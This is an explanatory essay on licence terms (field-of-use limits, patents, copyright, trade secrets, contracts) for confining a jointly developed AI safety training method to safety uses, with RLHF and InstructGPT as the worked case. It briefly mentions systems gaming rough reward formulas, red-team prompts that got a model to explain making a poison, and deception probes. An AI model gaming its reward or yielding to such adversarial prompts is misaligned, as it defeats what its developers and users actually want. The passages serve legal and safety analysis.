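# Field-of-use restrictions and other licence terms for limiting jointly developed AI safety techniques to safety uses

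## Why AI developers might limit a shared safety method

A licence is permission from the owner of a legal right. A patent owner can stop other people from making or using the invention, and a patent licence is the owner's promise not to stop a particular licensee. The permission can be limited to certain uses. A company that holds the patent on an engine might license a manufacturer to build it only for trucks. If the manufacturer then builds one for a boat, it infringes the patent just as an unlicensed manufacturer would.

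Lawyers call the trucks-only term a field-of-use restriction, and the boat an out-of-field use. The restriction lets the licensee use an invention, a written work or know-how only for stated purposes or in stated markets. (Know-how is practical technical knowledge, often unpatented, that may count as a trade secret while it stays secret.) The parties can define the field by naming the uses they allow or the ones they exclude. The usual motive is money. For example, a chemical company may license one firm to make a product for farmers and another to make it for home gardeners, and earn a royalty from both.

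Companies that compete to sell AI systems also have an interest in keeping those systems safe, and they sometimes work on safety together. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI was doing so with Anthropic and Google DeepMind in September 2026 and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. But a technique that makes an AI system safer can be dual-use, meaning that it also makes the system more capable or helps it sell. The joint developers (the competing companies that create the technique and agree on its licence terms) may want the safety without the commercial boost. A field-of-use restriction seems the obvious way to separate the two.

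Limiting a training method to certain uses is harder than limiting the engine in the example. Trucks and boats are separate objects, but a training method produces a single model, and customers get that model with everything the method did to it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is probably the clearest case. It began as safety research with authors from two rival labs, and within five years one of those labs was using it to improve its main product.

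### How human comparisons train an AI system

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts itself to score higher next time. This works well when somebody can write the score down as a formula, as in a game with points. Nobody has a good formula for scrambling an egg or for giving a helpful answer, and a system that trains on a rough formula often satisfies the formula while missing what its designers wanted. RLHF takes the score from people's judgements instead:

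1. The AI system produces two attempts at a task, and a person says which is better.
2. Developers collect many such comparisons and use them to train a second network, the reward model, which learns to predict the person's choice. Its output is a number: the higher the number, the more a person would probably like the attempt.
3. Developers then train the AI system by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model supplying the score.
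4. As the system changes, people compare its newer attempts and developers update the reward model.

The reward model is used because a system may need thousands of hours of practice, far more than people could grade by hand. A few hundred or a few thousand human judgements therefore have to take the place of millions.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that learning from human preferences could work with modern neural networks. The researchers worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and their stated safety concern was the gap between what people value and what a reinforcement-learning system pursues. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a video-game player, and each person picked the better clip, called the two equal, or declined to compare them.

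The mathematics is short. Let R1 and R2 be the total rewards that the reward model assigns to the two clips. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

P(first preferred) = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2)).

If the totals are equal, the prediction is 50%. If the first clip is one point ahead, it is about 73%, and if it is two points ahead, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the choices people made. Chess ratings use the same idea to convert a gap in rating into a chance of winning. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because human raters still make mistakes when one clip is plainly better.

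On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons brought the system close to the performance of one trained on the true score. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons for each of seven games, the system learned a good deal on most of them and beat ordinary reinforcement learning on the driving game Enduro, but it never got past the first level of Qbert. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, for which no score existed, from 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour.

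Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. The authors estimated that the labour for 5,000 Atari labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for computing. At those prices, paying for human feedback was no barrier to copying the method.

When people supplied all their comparisons at the start of training and none later, the learned reward captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on indefinitely. A reward model only approximates what people want, so they have to keep supplying comparisons. The system learns whatever qualities they reward together, whether caution, charm or usefulness.

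### From safety research to product

Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model. They hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and rank the model's own answers from best to worst. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate the examples, then trained the reward model on ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. The last stage used 31,000 prompts and needed no human labels because the reward model scored the answers. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

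The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to answers from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when the researchers added worked examples to GPT-3's prompt. The researchers concluded that the method had done more to make the model helpful than a hundredfold increase in size. The final training stage took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself.

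These results measure preference rather than revenue, but most of the test prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who had asked for help with tasks such as drafting text, answering questions, brainstorming and rewriting. People who had produced none of the training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. OpenAI acted on the result in January 2022 by making the InstructGPT models the default on its paid service for developers. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described this as the first application of the company's alignment research to its product.

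The same models also showed safety gains. On tasks where the answer should rest only on the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On a test of common falsehoods, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. When instructed to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when the researchers asked for something toxic, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. Much of what InstructGPT had learned was to do as users asked, which is commercially valuable but improves safety only when the request is benign.

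It is hard to say which of these gains a safety-only licence would have covered. Fewer fabrications make a model safer, but also more valuable to an office that uses it to summarise documents. At least in this experiment, OpenAI could not have obtained one gain without the other, because training used a single reward score for both.

People who work on AI safety still disagree about how much the method sped up the industry. Some hold that human feedback was the main difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in late 2022, and therefore much of the reason for the investment that followed. Others think that imitating good example conversations would have worked nearly as well, that the chat format and easy access mattered more, and that another developer would soon have built the same thing. The disagreement matters to anyone drafting a licence, because restricting one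 method slows nobody down if an unrestricted substitute is almost as good.

In 2026 developers use human feedback as one of several training signals. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists it alongside rewards based on checking answers against a known solution and rewards based on written scoring guides. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends checkable rewards wherever the task allows them and learned reward models for qualities such as open-ended helpfulness. Companies still use human judgements in commercial work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions paid workers who help improve the company's models through "preference selection".

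A developer no longer needs to collect human judgements itself. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses no new labels in its human-feedback stage. It relies on a reward model that another group had already released, which reflects the human comparisons used to train it. A licence that covered only the steps of the method, and not the reward models it produces, would leave a fairly large gap.

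### Three labs and one method

Suppose three competing labs, A, B and C, develop a new training method together. It resembles RLHF and makes a model much less likely to deceive its users. It also makes the model more reliable on long office tasks, which customers will pay for. The labs agree to use the method only for safety.

Developers could have different reasons for limiting a shared safety method. Lab A sells the best products and will not share its safety research if B and C can use it to catch up. Lab B has supplied most of the data and would resent a rival profiting from it. Lab C thinks AI is advancing too fast for safety work to keep pace and sees little point in a safety project that speeds up AI development. All three can sign the same clause, but they may want it to mean different things. A and B want protection from each other, while C wants nobody, including itself, to benefit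 commercially.

A serious argument against a safety-only clause is that it gives developers less reason to adopt the method. Safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance a developer gives up to make a model safer. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on several standard language tests, but the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training material back in. Ouyang and colleagues warned that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax, and they counted RLHF's low tax in its favour. A safety-only clause removes the commercial benefit that would otherwise offset the method's costs. If lab A may not profit from the method, it has less reason to put it into the models that the public uses, where safety matters most.

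So the labs would probably want to train commercial models with the method, but only to make them more honest, not to improve their performance. A large part of the problem is whether anyone can write that distinction into enforceable licence terms.

The labs have four tools, which they can combine. The first is a field limit, under which each lab is licensed to use the method only for safety purposes. The second is a grantback, which requires a licensee to license or assign its improvements to the licensor or to the other joint developers, so that if lab B finds a better version, A and C get it too. The third is a royalty-free or open licence for outsiders. Under a royalty-free licence they would pay nothing, and under an open licence the labs would publish the method or its code for anyone to take, perhaps with a behavioural-use clause that forbids listed kinds of use. The fourth is a patent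 pledge, a public promise not to enforce patents, or to license them freely, often on conditions. The labs could require users to keep to safety work.

### Is it lawful, and can anyone enforce it?

Each of these tools must be lawful for competitors to agree to, and someone must be able to enforce it against a lab that violates it.

The first test is mostly a matter of antitrust law, which protects competition between businesses. In the United States the central provision is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A lab that decides alone to keep a method out of its products does not violate it. If three labs promise one another to do so, they have made an agreement, which a court would judge in one of two main ways. Under the per se rule, courts condemn certain agreements without asking what effects they had. The standard example is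 price fixing, and courts usually treat agreements between rivals to divide up customers or territories the same way. Defendants cannot defend such an agreement by proving that their prices were fair or their motives good. Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, where the court weighs the harms to competition against the benefits. The challenger must first show real harm. The defendants can answer that the agreement made possible something buyers value, such as a product none of them could have built alone, and the challenger can reply that a milder restriction would have achieved the same thing.

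A lawyer challenging the three labs' agreement would argue that it looks like a pact to compete less, because three rivals have promised not to improve their products with the best method available. The labs' own lawyers would reply that the method would not exist without the joint project, which the labs would not have undertaken without the limit. If a court accepts that, it may treat the limit as an ancillary restraint, meaning one that is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project, and judge it together with the project. Much depends on details such as exactly what the labs gave up and whether each stayed free to develop rival methods on its own.

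Enforcement raises different problems. Suppose lab A suspects that lab B has used the method to improve a coding assistant. A needs a legal right that covers what B did. This could be a patent, although it is uncertain whether US law allows patents on training methods at all. It could also be copyright in the code, a trade secret, or the contract, which binds B but not a stranger who learns the method from a published paper. A also needs proof that B used the method. The owner of the engine patent can inspect the boat, but lab B trains its models on its own computers, and its coding assistant may have improved for any number of reasons, most of them unrelated to the method.

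## Which legal rights can carry a restriction

Patent, copyright, trade secret and contract cover different things, so lab A's case against lab B depends on which part of the joint method B has misused. A patent applies even to someone who independently invents the same thing later. Copyright covers the wording of a text or program but not the ideas in it. Trade secret law protects valuable information from people who steal it, or who misuse it after receiving it in confidence, but only while it stays secret. A contract can cover almost any subject, but it binds only those who agreed to it.

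These rights cover some parts of a training method better than others. The parts are the steps of the procedure, the code that carries them out, datasets such as the human comparisons used in RLHF, the weights (the numbers that training leaves in the finished model), and unwritten know-how, such as which settings ruin a training run.

| Part of the method | Patent | Copyright | Trade secret | Contract |
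|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Possible, if the claim describes a specific technical improvement | No | Until someone publishes it | Yes, against signatories |
| Code | Only for the steps it carries out | Yes, if people wrote it, but a rival can write its own version | While it stays secret | Yes, against signatories |
| Model weights | Doubtful: a claim to training steps covers making the weights, not the numbers | Probably not | While nobody releases them | Yes, though copyright law may override some terms |
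| Datasets | Rarely | Text that people wrote, and sometimes a creative selection | While they stay secret | Yes, though copyright law may override some terms |
| Unwritten know-how | Only what the inventors write down and claim | No | Yes, if the labs guard it | Yes, against signatories |

### Can anyone patent a training method?

A patent would be the labs' best protection against outsiders. A patent's claims are the numbered sentences that define what it covers, and the labs would need a method claim, which covers a series of steps rather than a physical product. But US law does not allow patents on abstract ideas, including mathematics, and training a model is mostly mathematics. Since *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014), courts have first asked whether a claim amounts to an abstract idea. If it does, they ask whether it adds an inventive concept beyond an instruction to carry out the idea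 on a computer.

In April 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears nearly all US patent appeals, applied the test to machine learning in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*. The case raised a new legal question, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* (2025). Recentive had patented ways of using machine learning to schedule live events and television programmes. The court held the patents ineligible because they applied generic machine learning to a new kind of data. But the judges left room for patents that disclose improvements to the models themselves, as Crouch's *“Do it on AI” claims are Abstract Ideas* (2025) points out. The Federal Circuit refused to rehear the case in July 2025, and the Supreme Court then declined to take it, according to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive’s Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning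 Claims* (2025).

The Patent Office treated a training method more favourably in *Ex parte Desjardins*, decided in September 2025. According to Lyon's *USPTO Reaffirms Patent Eligibility for AI Innovations*, the application came from Google DeepMind. The method dealt with "catastrophic forgetting", a model's tendency to lose an old skill while it learns a new one. It adjusted the model's parameters to do well on a second task while protecting its performance on the first. An appeal board had rejected the claims as abstract mathematics. A review panel agreed that they contained a mathematical concept, but overturned the rejection because the claims as a whole captured an improvement in how the model itself operates.

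The Office made the decision precedential in November 2025. A month later, its deputy commissioner for patents issued instructions for applying it, *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (Kim, 2025). An examiner first checks whether the application describes the improvement in enough detail for a skilled reader to recognise it. A bare assertion that the method works better is not enough. The examiner then checks whether the claim includes the steps that produce the improvement.

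A patent claim that passes the eligibility test can still be rejected on other grounds. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Eyes on AI* notes that the panel left in place a separate rejection of the DeepMind claims under section 103, which bars patents on obvious inventions. Patent Office guidance also does not bind the courts, and the next court decision went against the patent owner.

That decision was *Dental Monitoring v. Align Technology*, from July 2026. The patents covered software that examined photographs of patients' teeth with a "deep learning device", and the owner stressed that the device had to learn from more than 1,000 labelled dental images. Sterne Kessler's *Incident to the Very Nature of Machine Learning* explains that the Federal Circuit treated training on specialised data as a conventional part of machine learning. The patents also listed suitable off-the-shelf networks, which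 made it hard to argue that the network was new. The ruling is nonprecedential, so later panels need not follow it. Morgan Lewis' *All Bark, No Bite* (2026) observes that the court announced no categorical rule against deep learning patents.

If Labs A, B and C claimed "training a model on conversations that people have graded for honesty", the claim would look much like the dental claim, because it describes ordinary training on new data. A good deal of safety research is open to that objection. Much of what was new in InstructGPT, for instance, was the contractors' examples and rankings, and a challenger would argue that OpenAI had fed them into established techniques. A claim to a particular way of adjusting the parameters so that the model deceives less without losing its other skills would be closer to *Desjardins*, though it is uncertain whether a court would count less deception as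 a technical improvement.

The safer wording is awkward for a group that wants a safety-only limit, because the labs would be telling the Patent Office that their method makes a model work better while promising one another not to use it to improve products. The two positions are legally consistent, but a lab accused of out-of-field use would quote the application in its defence.

Even a valid method claim does not cover every use of a technique. A company infringes the claim by carrying out its steps in the United States, so training the model in a foreign data centre may avoid infringement. Someone who only chats with the finished model does not carry out the training steps. Patent exhaustion, the rule that an authorised sale of a patented item ends the patent owner's control over that item, may limit the owner's rights further.

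### Publication and secrecy

The labs cannot both patent a procedure and keep it secret. An applicant must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, and the Patent Office normally publishes the application 18 months after the first filing. The procedure is then public, even if no patent is granted.

AI researchers often publish before applying for a patent. In the US, an inventor has one year after publishing to apply, while in Europe publication before filing generally rules out a patent. Christiano and colleagues described RLHF in a 2017 paper, so unless its inventors applied within a year, nobody could later obtain a US patent on what the paper described.

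Using a method secretly for years and patenting it later is risky too. In *Celanese v. ITC* (2024), the Federal Circuit held that a company could not validly patent a secret process because it had sold sweetener made by that process more than a year before applying. A lab that trains a commercial model with a secret method could face the same argument, although selling access to a model is not quite the same as selling a physical product.

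Trade secret law suits AI training in one respect, since customers see the model but not the steps that produced it. It can also support a field limit directly, because under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 a company can misappropriate a secret by using it without consent after receiving it under a duty to limit its use. If lab B accepts the method in confidence and for safety work only, then uses it for something else, lab A may have a trade secret claim as well as a contract claim.

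The weakness of trade secrecy is that the law permits independent discovery and reverse engineering, and a single publication ends the secret for all three labs. Staff who change jobs can also carry know-how to a rival, where it is hard to trace. The labs might sensibly patent and publish the core procedure but keep the datasets and the record of failed experiments confidential. Outsiders would then need a licence to use the procedure, and would still lack much of what makes it work well.

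### Three owners and no veto

If the patent issues with researchers from all three labs among the inventors, and each lab owns its researchers' inventions, as employers usually arrange, then each lab owns a share of the entire patent. By default, nothing then limits the method to safety uses. Under 35 U.S.C. 262, unless the owners agree otherwise, each may use the invention without the others' consent and without paying them. Lab B can start training its coding assistant with the method the day the patent issues, and A and C cannot sue B for infringement because B co-owns the patent. Courts also let each co-owner grant non-exclusive licences alone, so B could license a fourth company, D, for any purpose.

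All co-owners must also normally join an infringement suit, so any one of them can block it by staying out. In *Ethicon v. U.S. Surgical* (1998), Ethicon held an exclusive licence to a patent on a surgical instrument and sued U.S. Surgical for infringement. U.S. Surgical found an electronics technician whom the patent did not name as an inventor, and took a licence from him. The Federal Circuit decided that the technician had helped to invent the subject of two of the patent's 55 claims and therefore co-owned the whole patent. He would not join the suit, so the case ended. In *STC.UNM v. Intel* (2014), the same court refused to force an unwilling co-owner to join a suit.

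So the limit has to come from a contract. Each lab would promise to use the method only for safety, to license others only on the same terms, and to join any suit the group decides to bring. Courts will enforce the promise to join a suit. Each lab would also promise to sell its share only to a buyer who accepts these obligations. B would still be an owner, so if it broke the field limit, A's claim would probably be for breach of contract rather than patent infringement. If B granted D a forbidden licence, A could sue B, but A would have no contract with D.

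Alternatively, the labs could transfer the patent to a separate company or nonprofit that licenses each of them for safety work only. Lab B would then be a licensee, and its out-of-field training could be infringement as well as a breach of contract. The new owner could sue without getting all three labs to agree. It would also keep the patent if lab C went bankrupt or a less scrupulous company bought the lab.

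If each lab can veto the separate owner's decisions, C can block a suit against an outsider just as a co-owner could. The separate owner may also struggle to get an injunction, a court order to stop. Since *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent owner seeking one has had to show, among other things, that money would not repair the harm, which is harder for a body that sells nothing. Without an injunction, the labs might get a royalty from B but be unable to make it stop.

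Lab B could also argue that the patent is invalid, as licensees are generally free to do, and after *Recentive* that is a serious threat to any patent on training. A separate owner is therefore probably better than joint ownership if the patent is strong, but the labs would still need a contract, because that owner has only the rights they transfer to it and cannot own their researchers' experience.

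### What copyright covers

Copyright arises as soon as someone writes down an original work, without any application. It has never covered procedures, however original. *Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) traces this rule to *Baker v. Selden* (1879), in which the Supreme Court held that copyright in a book about a bookkeeping system did not give the author exclusive rights in the system. Likewise, copyright in the labs' joint paper prevents Lab B from reprinting it but not from using the technique it describes.

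*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) is the most thorough treatment of the other parts. It examines whether AI companies can enforce the terms they attach to their models. Henderson and Lemley first argue that a copyright licence works because copying would be unlawful without it, so if nobody owns a copyright in the material, there may be nothing to license.

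Copyright doesn't give the company that built a model a way to restrict the use of the model's outputs. The US Copyright Office requires a human author, and it compares a user's prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist. If anyone has a claim to the outputs, it is likely to be a user who contributed something creative. Companies usually assign whatever rights they have to the user anyway.

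Henderson and Lemley think model weights also have a weak claim to copyright. Developers choose the data and the training methods, but an automated process sets the individual numbers. The numbers are also functional, because they make the model work and express nothing to a reader, and copyright excludes methods of operation. McCabe relies on the same distinction between function and expression.

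The best reply to the objection that model weights are unreadable and functional is that compiled software is too, yet courts treat copying it wholesale as infringement. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates a program that a person wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. That seems right for a model whose makers scraped most of their data from the web. It is less clearly right for a small reward model whose developers wrote and chose every training example, though even they would not have set the weights themselves.

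Copyright protects only some datasets. The United States has no separate right in databases, and copyright in a collection requires some creativity in the selection. Henderson and Lemley doubt that gathering whatever is available on the internet qualifies. A joint safety dataset could have stronger protection if the labs' employees write the example conversations, because the labs would then own copyright in the text.

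Lab B might reply that training on the text is fair use, which needs no permission. Courts have not settled the scope of that defence. McCabe cites two 2025 rulings in favour of AI developers, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. The same year, a Delaware judge rejected the defence of a legal research startup that had trained its system on Westlaw's case summaries. The Third Circuit has since ruled against the startup while stressing that the dispute was not about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. A contractual promise about the dataset would help the labs avoid much of this argument.

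Copyright protects code better than the other parts of a technique, provided that people wrote the code. The labs could license their training code for safety work only, and *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) confirms that a court can enforce conditions in a free software licence through copyright. However, a lab can sue for infringement only if the limit is a condition of the copyright permission. Courts treat other promises as ordinary contract terms. B can also easily avoid the restriction by reading the paper and writing its own code.

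### When copyright law defeats a contract

Because AI companies own so little, they depend on contracts. Henderson and Lemley see a problem with contracts too, which is preemption, the rule that federal law overrides state law that interferes with it. Contract law is state law and copyright law is federal, so a company may not be able to use a contract to restrict copying that Congress decided to leave free to everyone.

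Preemption comes in two forms. Express preemption rests on section 301 of the Copyright Act, which displaces state-law rights equivalent to copyright. Most courts ask whether the state claim requires an extra element that makes it different in kind from a claim about copying. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that a claim under a simple two-party contract is not preempted, since the contract binds only people who agreed to it, and many courts have followed. The Second Circuit has been stricter. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), a website that transcribed song lyrics it did not own accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of service. The court held the claim preempted because it was in effect a demand to control copying.

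Under conflict preemption, a court will not enforce a contract if doing so would obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve. Judge William Alsup relied on this doctrine in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), in which the social network X sued a company that collected and sold X users' public posts. X did not own the posts, and Alsup found that its claims would create a private copyright system that competed with federal copyright law. He also found that they would deprive the public of fair use and restrict material that Congress had left open.

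Among AI terms, this reasoning applies most strongly to bans on competition. OpenAI's terms, for example, have forbidden customers to use its outputs to develop competing models. Henderson and Lemley find this almost identical to *Genius*, because in both cases a company is trying to control how others copy and build on material it does not own. Such bans also look like bad policy, since the companies trained on other people's writing and call that fair use. Even if a promise not to compete is not preempted, it can conflict with antitrust law.

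Responsible-use terms, such as a ban on impersonating real people or writing malicious code, have a better chance because they concern the purpose of a use and the harm it does more than the copying. Henderson and Lemley imagine OpenAI suing the leaders of a disinformation campaign who had pasted ChatGPT's answers into social media. OpenAI's complaint would be about the deception, even though the campaign also copied text. Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be more sympathetic to such terms, except where a company uses one to disguise a commercial restriction. If Alsup's approach spreads, even these terms may be at risk.

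Non-commercial limits are harder to classify. A court might see one as an indirect demand for payment from commercial users, and promises to pay usually survive express preemption. But the limit also excludes competitors however much they offer to pay, which makes it look more like a ban on competition.

In practice, a safety-only clause is closer to a ban on competing use than to a responsible-use term. It stops a rival from using the technique to build a better coding assistant, which would harm nobody except perhaps the other labs. Lab C's worry about the pace of AI is a public purpose of a sort, but a lawyer attacking the clause would quote what Labs A and B said about their rivalry.

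### What the courts have actually tested

Henderson and Lemley found that no model creator had sued for damages or an injunction over a breach of such terms, despite many known violations. Companies had suspended accounts, and Meta had sent copyright takedown notices when unofficial copies of its Llama model appeared online. Meta gave up as the copies spread and people contested the notices. Henderson and Lemley think companies have avoided suing for good reason, because the terms are legally weak.

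The absence of lawsuits has other possible explanations, some of which Henderson and Lemley give. An AI company that wins a case about its own terms helps every website that wants to enforce a "do not train" clause against it. Suspending an account is also quicker than suing. The absence of lawsuits is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears. Terms can also be effective without going to court, since corporate users may comply to avoid expensive litigation that they would probably win. Henderson and Lemley accept that some terms may be enforceable against users who actually agreed to them, especially in courts that follow *ProCD*.

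In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models and training their own models on the results. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports that Anthropic called this a violation of its terms of service. Gizmodo's *Everyone Wants to Build AI Using Someone Else’s Work* notes that the company did not accuse its rivals of anything definitively illegal. By April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through an industry nonprofit, the Frontier Model Forum, to detect such copying, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). These events are evidence that the labs take their terms seriously, but they don't show that a court would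 enforce them.

The closest test of a use limit involves data rather than a model. Fastcase, a legal research company, had licensed its data to Alexi, which makes AI tools for lawyers. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* describes their dispute over whether Alexi could use the data as source material for a generative AI product. Alexi said the agreement was never meant to prevent that. Fastcase ended the licence and sued for breach of contract and misappropriation of trade secrets, among other claims, and in December 2025 Alexi asked the court to restore the earlier arrangement. Parties to a licence are at least as likely to disagree about what a phrase like "safety purposes" allows.

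### A posted licence and a signed contract

Most of Henderson and Lemley's criticism concerns standard terms that a company posts for everyone. Users cannot bargain over these terms and often do not read them. Courts generally enforce terms that a user must click to accept, but not terms that are hard to find on a website. Many people never see an open model's original terms because someone else has re-uploaded the model with the licence changed or missing. These users have not agreed to the developer's terms, and if the weights have no copyright, the developer has no other obvious right to assert.

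An agreement among A, B and C would differ from posted terms because each lab would have lawyers, bargain over the wording and receive something in return. In *X Corp.*, Alsup expressly set aside the case of "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties". Henderson and Lemley suggest that courts might one day reserve *ProCD*'s protection for traditional signed contracts. The labs' agreement would still qualify for that protection.

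Section 301 also applies only to works in a fixed form, so a promise about unwritten know-how is largely outside it. A promise to keep a procedure confidential and use it only for agreed purposes resembles an ordinary confidentiality agreement more than a private copyright. Patent law leaves room for such agreements too. In *Aronson v. Quick Point Pencil* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a promise to pay royalties on a keyholder design even though the inventor never got a patent and anyone could copy the design. That case concerned payment rather than a limit on use, so it helps the labs only by analogy.

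Copyright law can preempt even a negotiated contract. The Second Circuit reached a result similar to *Genius* in a 2019 dispute between two businesses, *Universal Instruments v. Micro Systems Engineering*. The labs would be safer choosing courts that follow *ProCD* and basing the promise on confidential information and the purpose of the training rather than on the copying of weights or outputs. California, where several of the leading labs are based, voids most agreements not to compete, but its Supreme Court held in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020) that courts must judge restraints between businesses under the rule of reason rather than void them automatically.

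A signed contract also lets the labs agree in advance on the remedy for a breach. Henderson and Lemley expect damages for breach of posted terms to be hard to prove. Damages would be hard to prove here too, because it is hard to measure what A lost when B's coding assistant improved. The labs could agree on a reasonable sum in damages, or agree that A may ask an arbitrator to order B to stop.

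## How to write a safety-only field of use

Labs A, B and C are willing to sign a contract, so their lawyers have to define "safety" in it. A clause that simply said "safety purposes" would be close to useless once the labs disagreed. Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, advise anyone who restricts the use of AI through a licence to ask how they would detect a violation. The lawyers can also test the wording by asking whether an arbitrator with full access to lab B's records could tell if B had breached the clause.

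The lawyers could draw the line by the purpose of a use, by the activity, by the system the method is applied to, by its measured effect, or by a list of forbidden uses. Wording that suits one technique often fails on another, so they should try each version on several:

- Training from human feedback, which changes the model itself.
- A probe, which is a small program that reads the numbers inside a model while it works and estimates, for example, whether its answer is deceptive.
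- A set of adversarial prompts, meaning requests that testers write to trick a model into misbehaving.
- A classifier that screens users' requests and blocks the harmful ones before they reach the model.

All four have commercial uses. A probe might also detect uncertainty in a small model, so a company can save money by sending only difficult questions to a larger one. Adversarial prompts can expose weaknesses in a rival's product. With different training examples, the classifier could stop a shop's chatbot from discussing competitors.

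### Purpose

The labs might write:

> Licensee may use the Method only for the purpose of reducing the risk that an AI system causes serious harm.

To prove a breach, lab A would need evidence, such as project plans, emails and budget requests, of what people at lab B intended. Courts decide questions of purpose in many areas of law, and a memo proposing to "use the honesty method to win the banking contract" would probably be enough. The clause also works fairly well for the classifier, because keeping a chatbot from mentioning competitors has no plausible safety purpose.

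It fails for training. Suppose a user asks B's office assistant to summarise a spreadsheet that is missing. The assistant could make up plausible figures or reply that there is no file. People prefer the second answer, and B trains its model on thousands of similar comparisons. The model now deceives users less often, and an accountant will pay more for it. The same training had both effects, so there is no separate act, like building the boat, for the licence to forbid.

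B's engineers probably wanted both effects, so the lawyers would have to decide how much commercial motive to allow. If safety must be the "sole" purpose, B can rarely use the method on a commercial model. If safety must be the "primary" purpose, B will describe every project as mainly about safety. If safety only has to be "a" purpose, the clause permits nearly everything.

Changes in how researchers measure safety make the problem worse. Tests have usually counted a model as safe when it refuses a harmful request. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes recent work that also measures whether the answer is helpful, for instance by explaining the refusal. A lab that trains for safety in this sense also trains for helpfulness.

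### Activity

A limit on activities avoids the question of motive:

> Licensee may use the Method to test or monitor an AI system. Licensee may not use the Method, or any result of using it, to train or modify an AI system.

Here the evidence would be code, training logs and records of which data went into which model. The clause works for a probe that monitors a model in use, and for the classifier if the labs specify that monitoring includes blocking. But it bans training from human feedback altogether. If the labs add an exception for "safety training", they will have to argue about purpose again.

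The words "any result" also cause a problem. Suppose B tries 1,000 adversarial prompts, and 30 of them get its model to explain how to make a poison. Under this clause, B may discover the flaw but not train the model to correct it. If the labs delete those words, B can use the test questions as a training method by putting all 1,000 prompts into its training data. The labs could allow training that repairs a fault found in testing, but someone would then have to decide what counts as a fault, such as whether a bad answer about tax does.

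B can also benefit without training anything. It could run the probe on ten candidate models and release the one with the best readings. The clause should therefore specify whether B may use test results to choose between products.

### System

Another approach is to keep the method away from commercial products:

> Licensee may apply the Method only to the research models in Schedule 1. Licensee may not offer those models to customers or use their outputs to train other models.

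Deployment records would show which models B's customers were using, and training records would show where those models came from. The boundary is fairly clear, but it loses most of the benefit. A probe confined to research models cannot catch deception in the model that the public uses, and a classifier is of little use where there are no customers. The clause also lets B's own staff use a research model to write code for the next product.

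Adversarial prompts are hard to confine to safety uses. A prompt that works on a research model may also work on a commercial one, and engineers who have seen it succeed will know what to look for.

A better version would let the labs use the method on commercial systems, but only in components separate from the main model. That would suit the probe and the classifier, but not human feedback, which works by changing the main model.

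### A list of forbidden uses

The labs could instead allow everything except what they name:

> Licensee may use the Method for any purpose except (a) training a model on software-engineering tasks, (b) increasing the time or money that users spend on a product, or (c) attacking another company's system without that company's consent.

Lab A would then have something specific to look for, such as a dataset full of programming tasks or an experiment that measured how long users stayed. Many public AI licences already contain such lists. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) found that the lists' wording overlaps a good deal, but that tools for tracking whether users obey them are "severely lacking".

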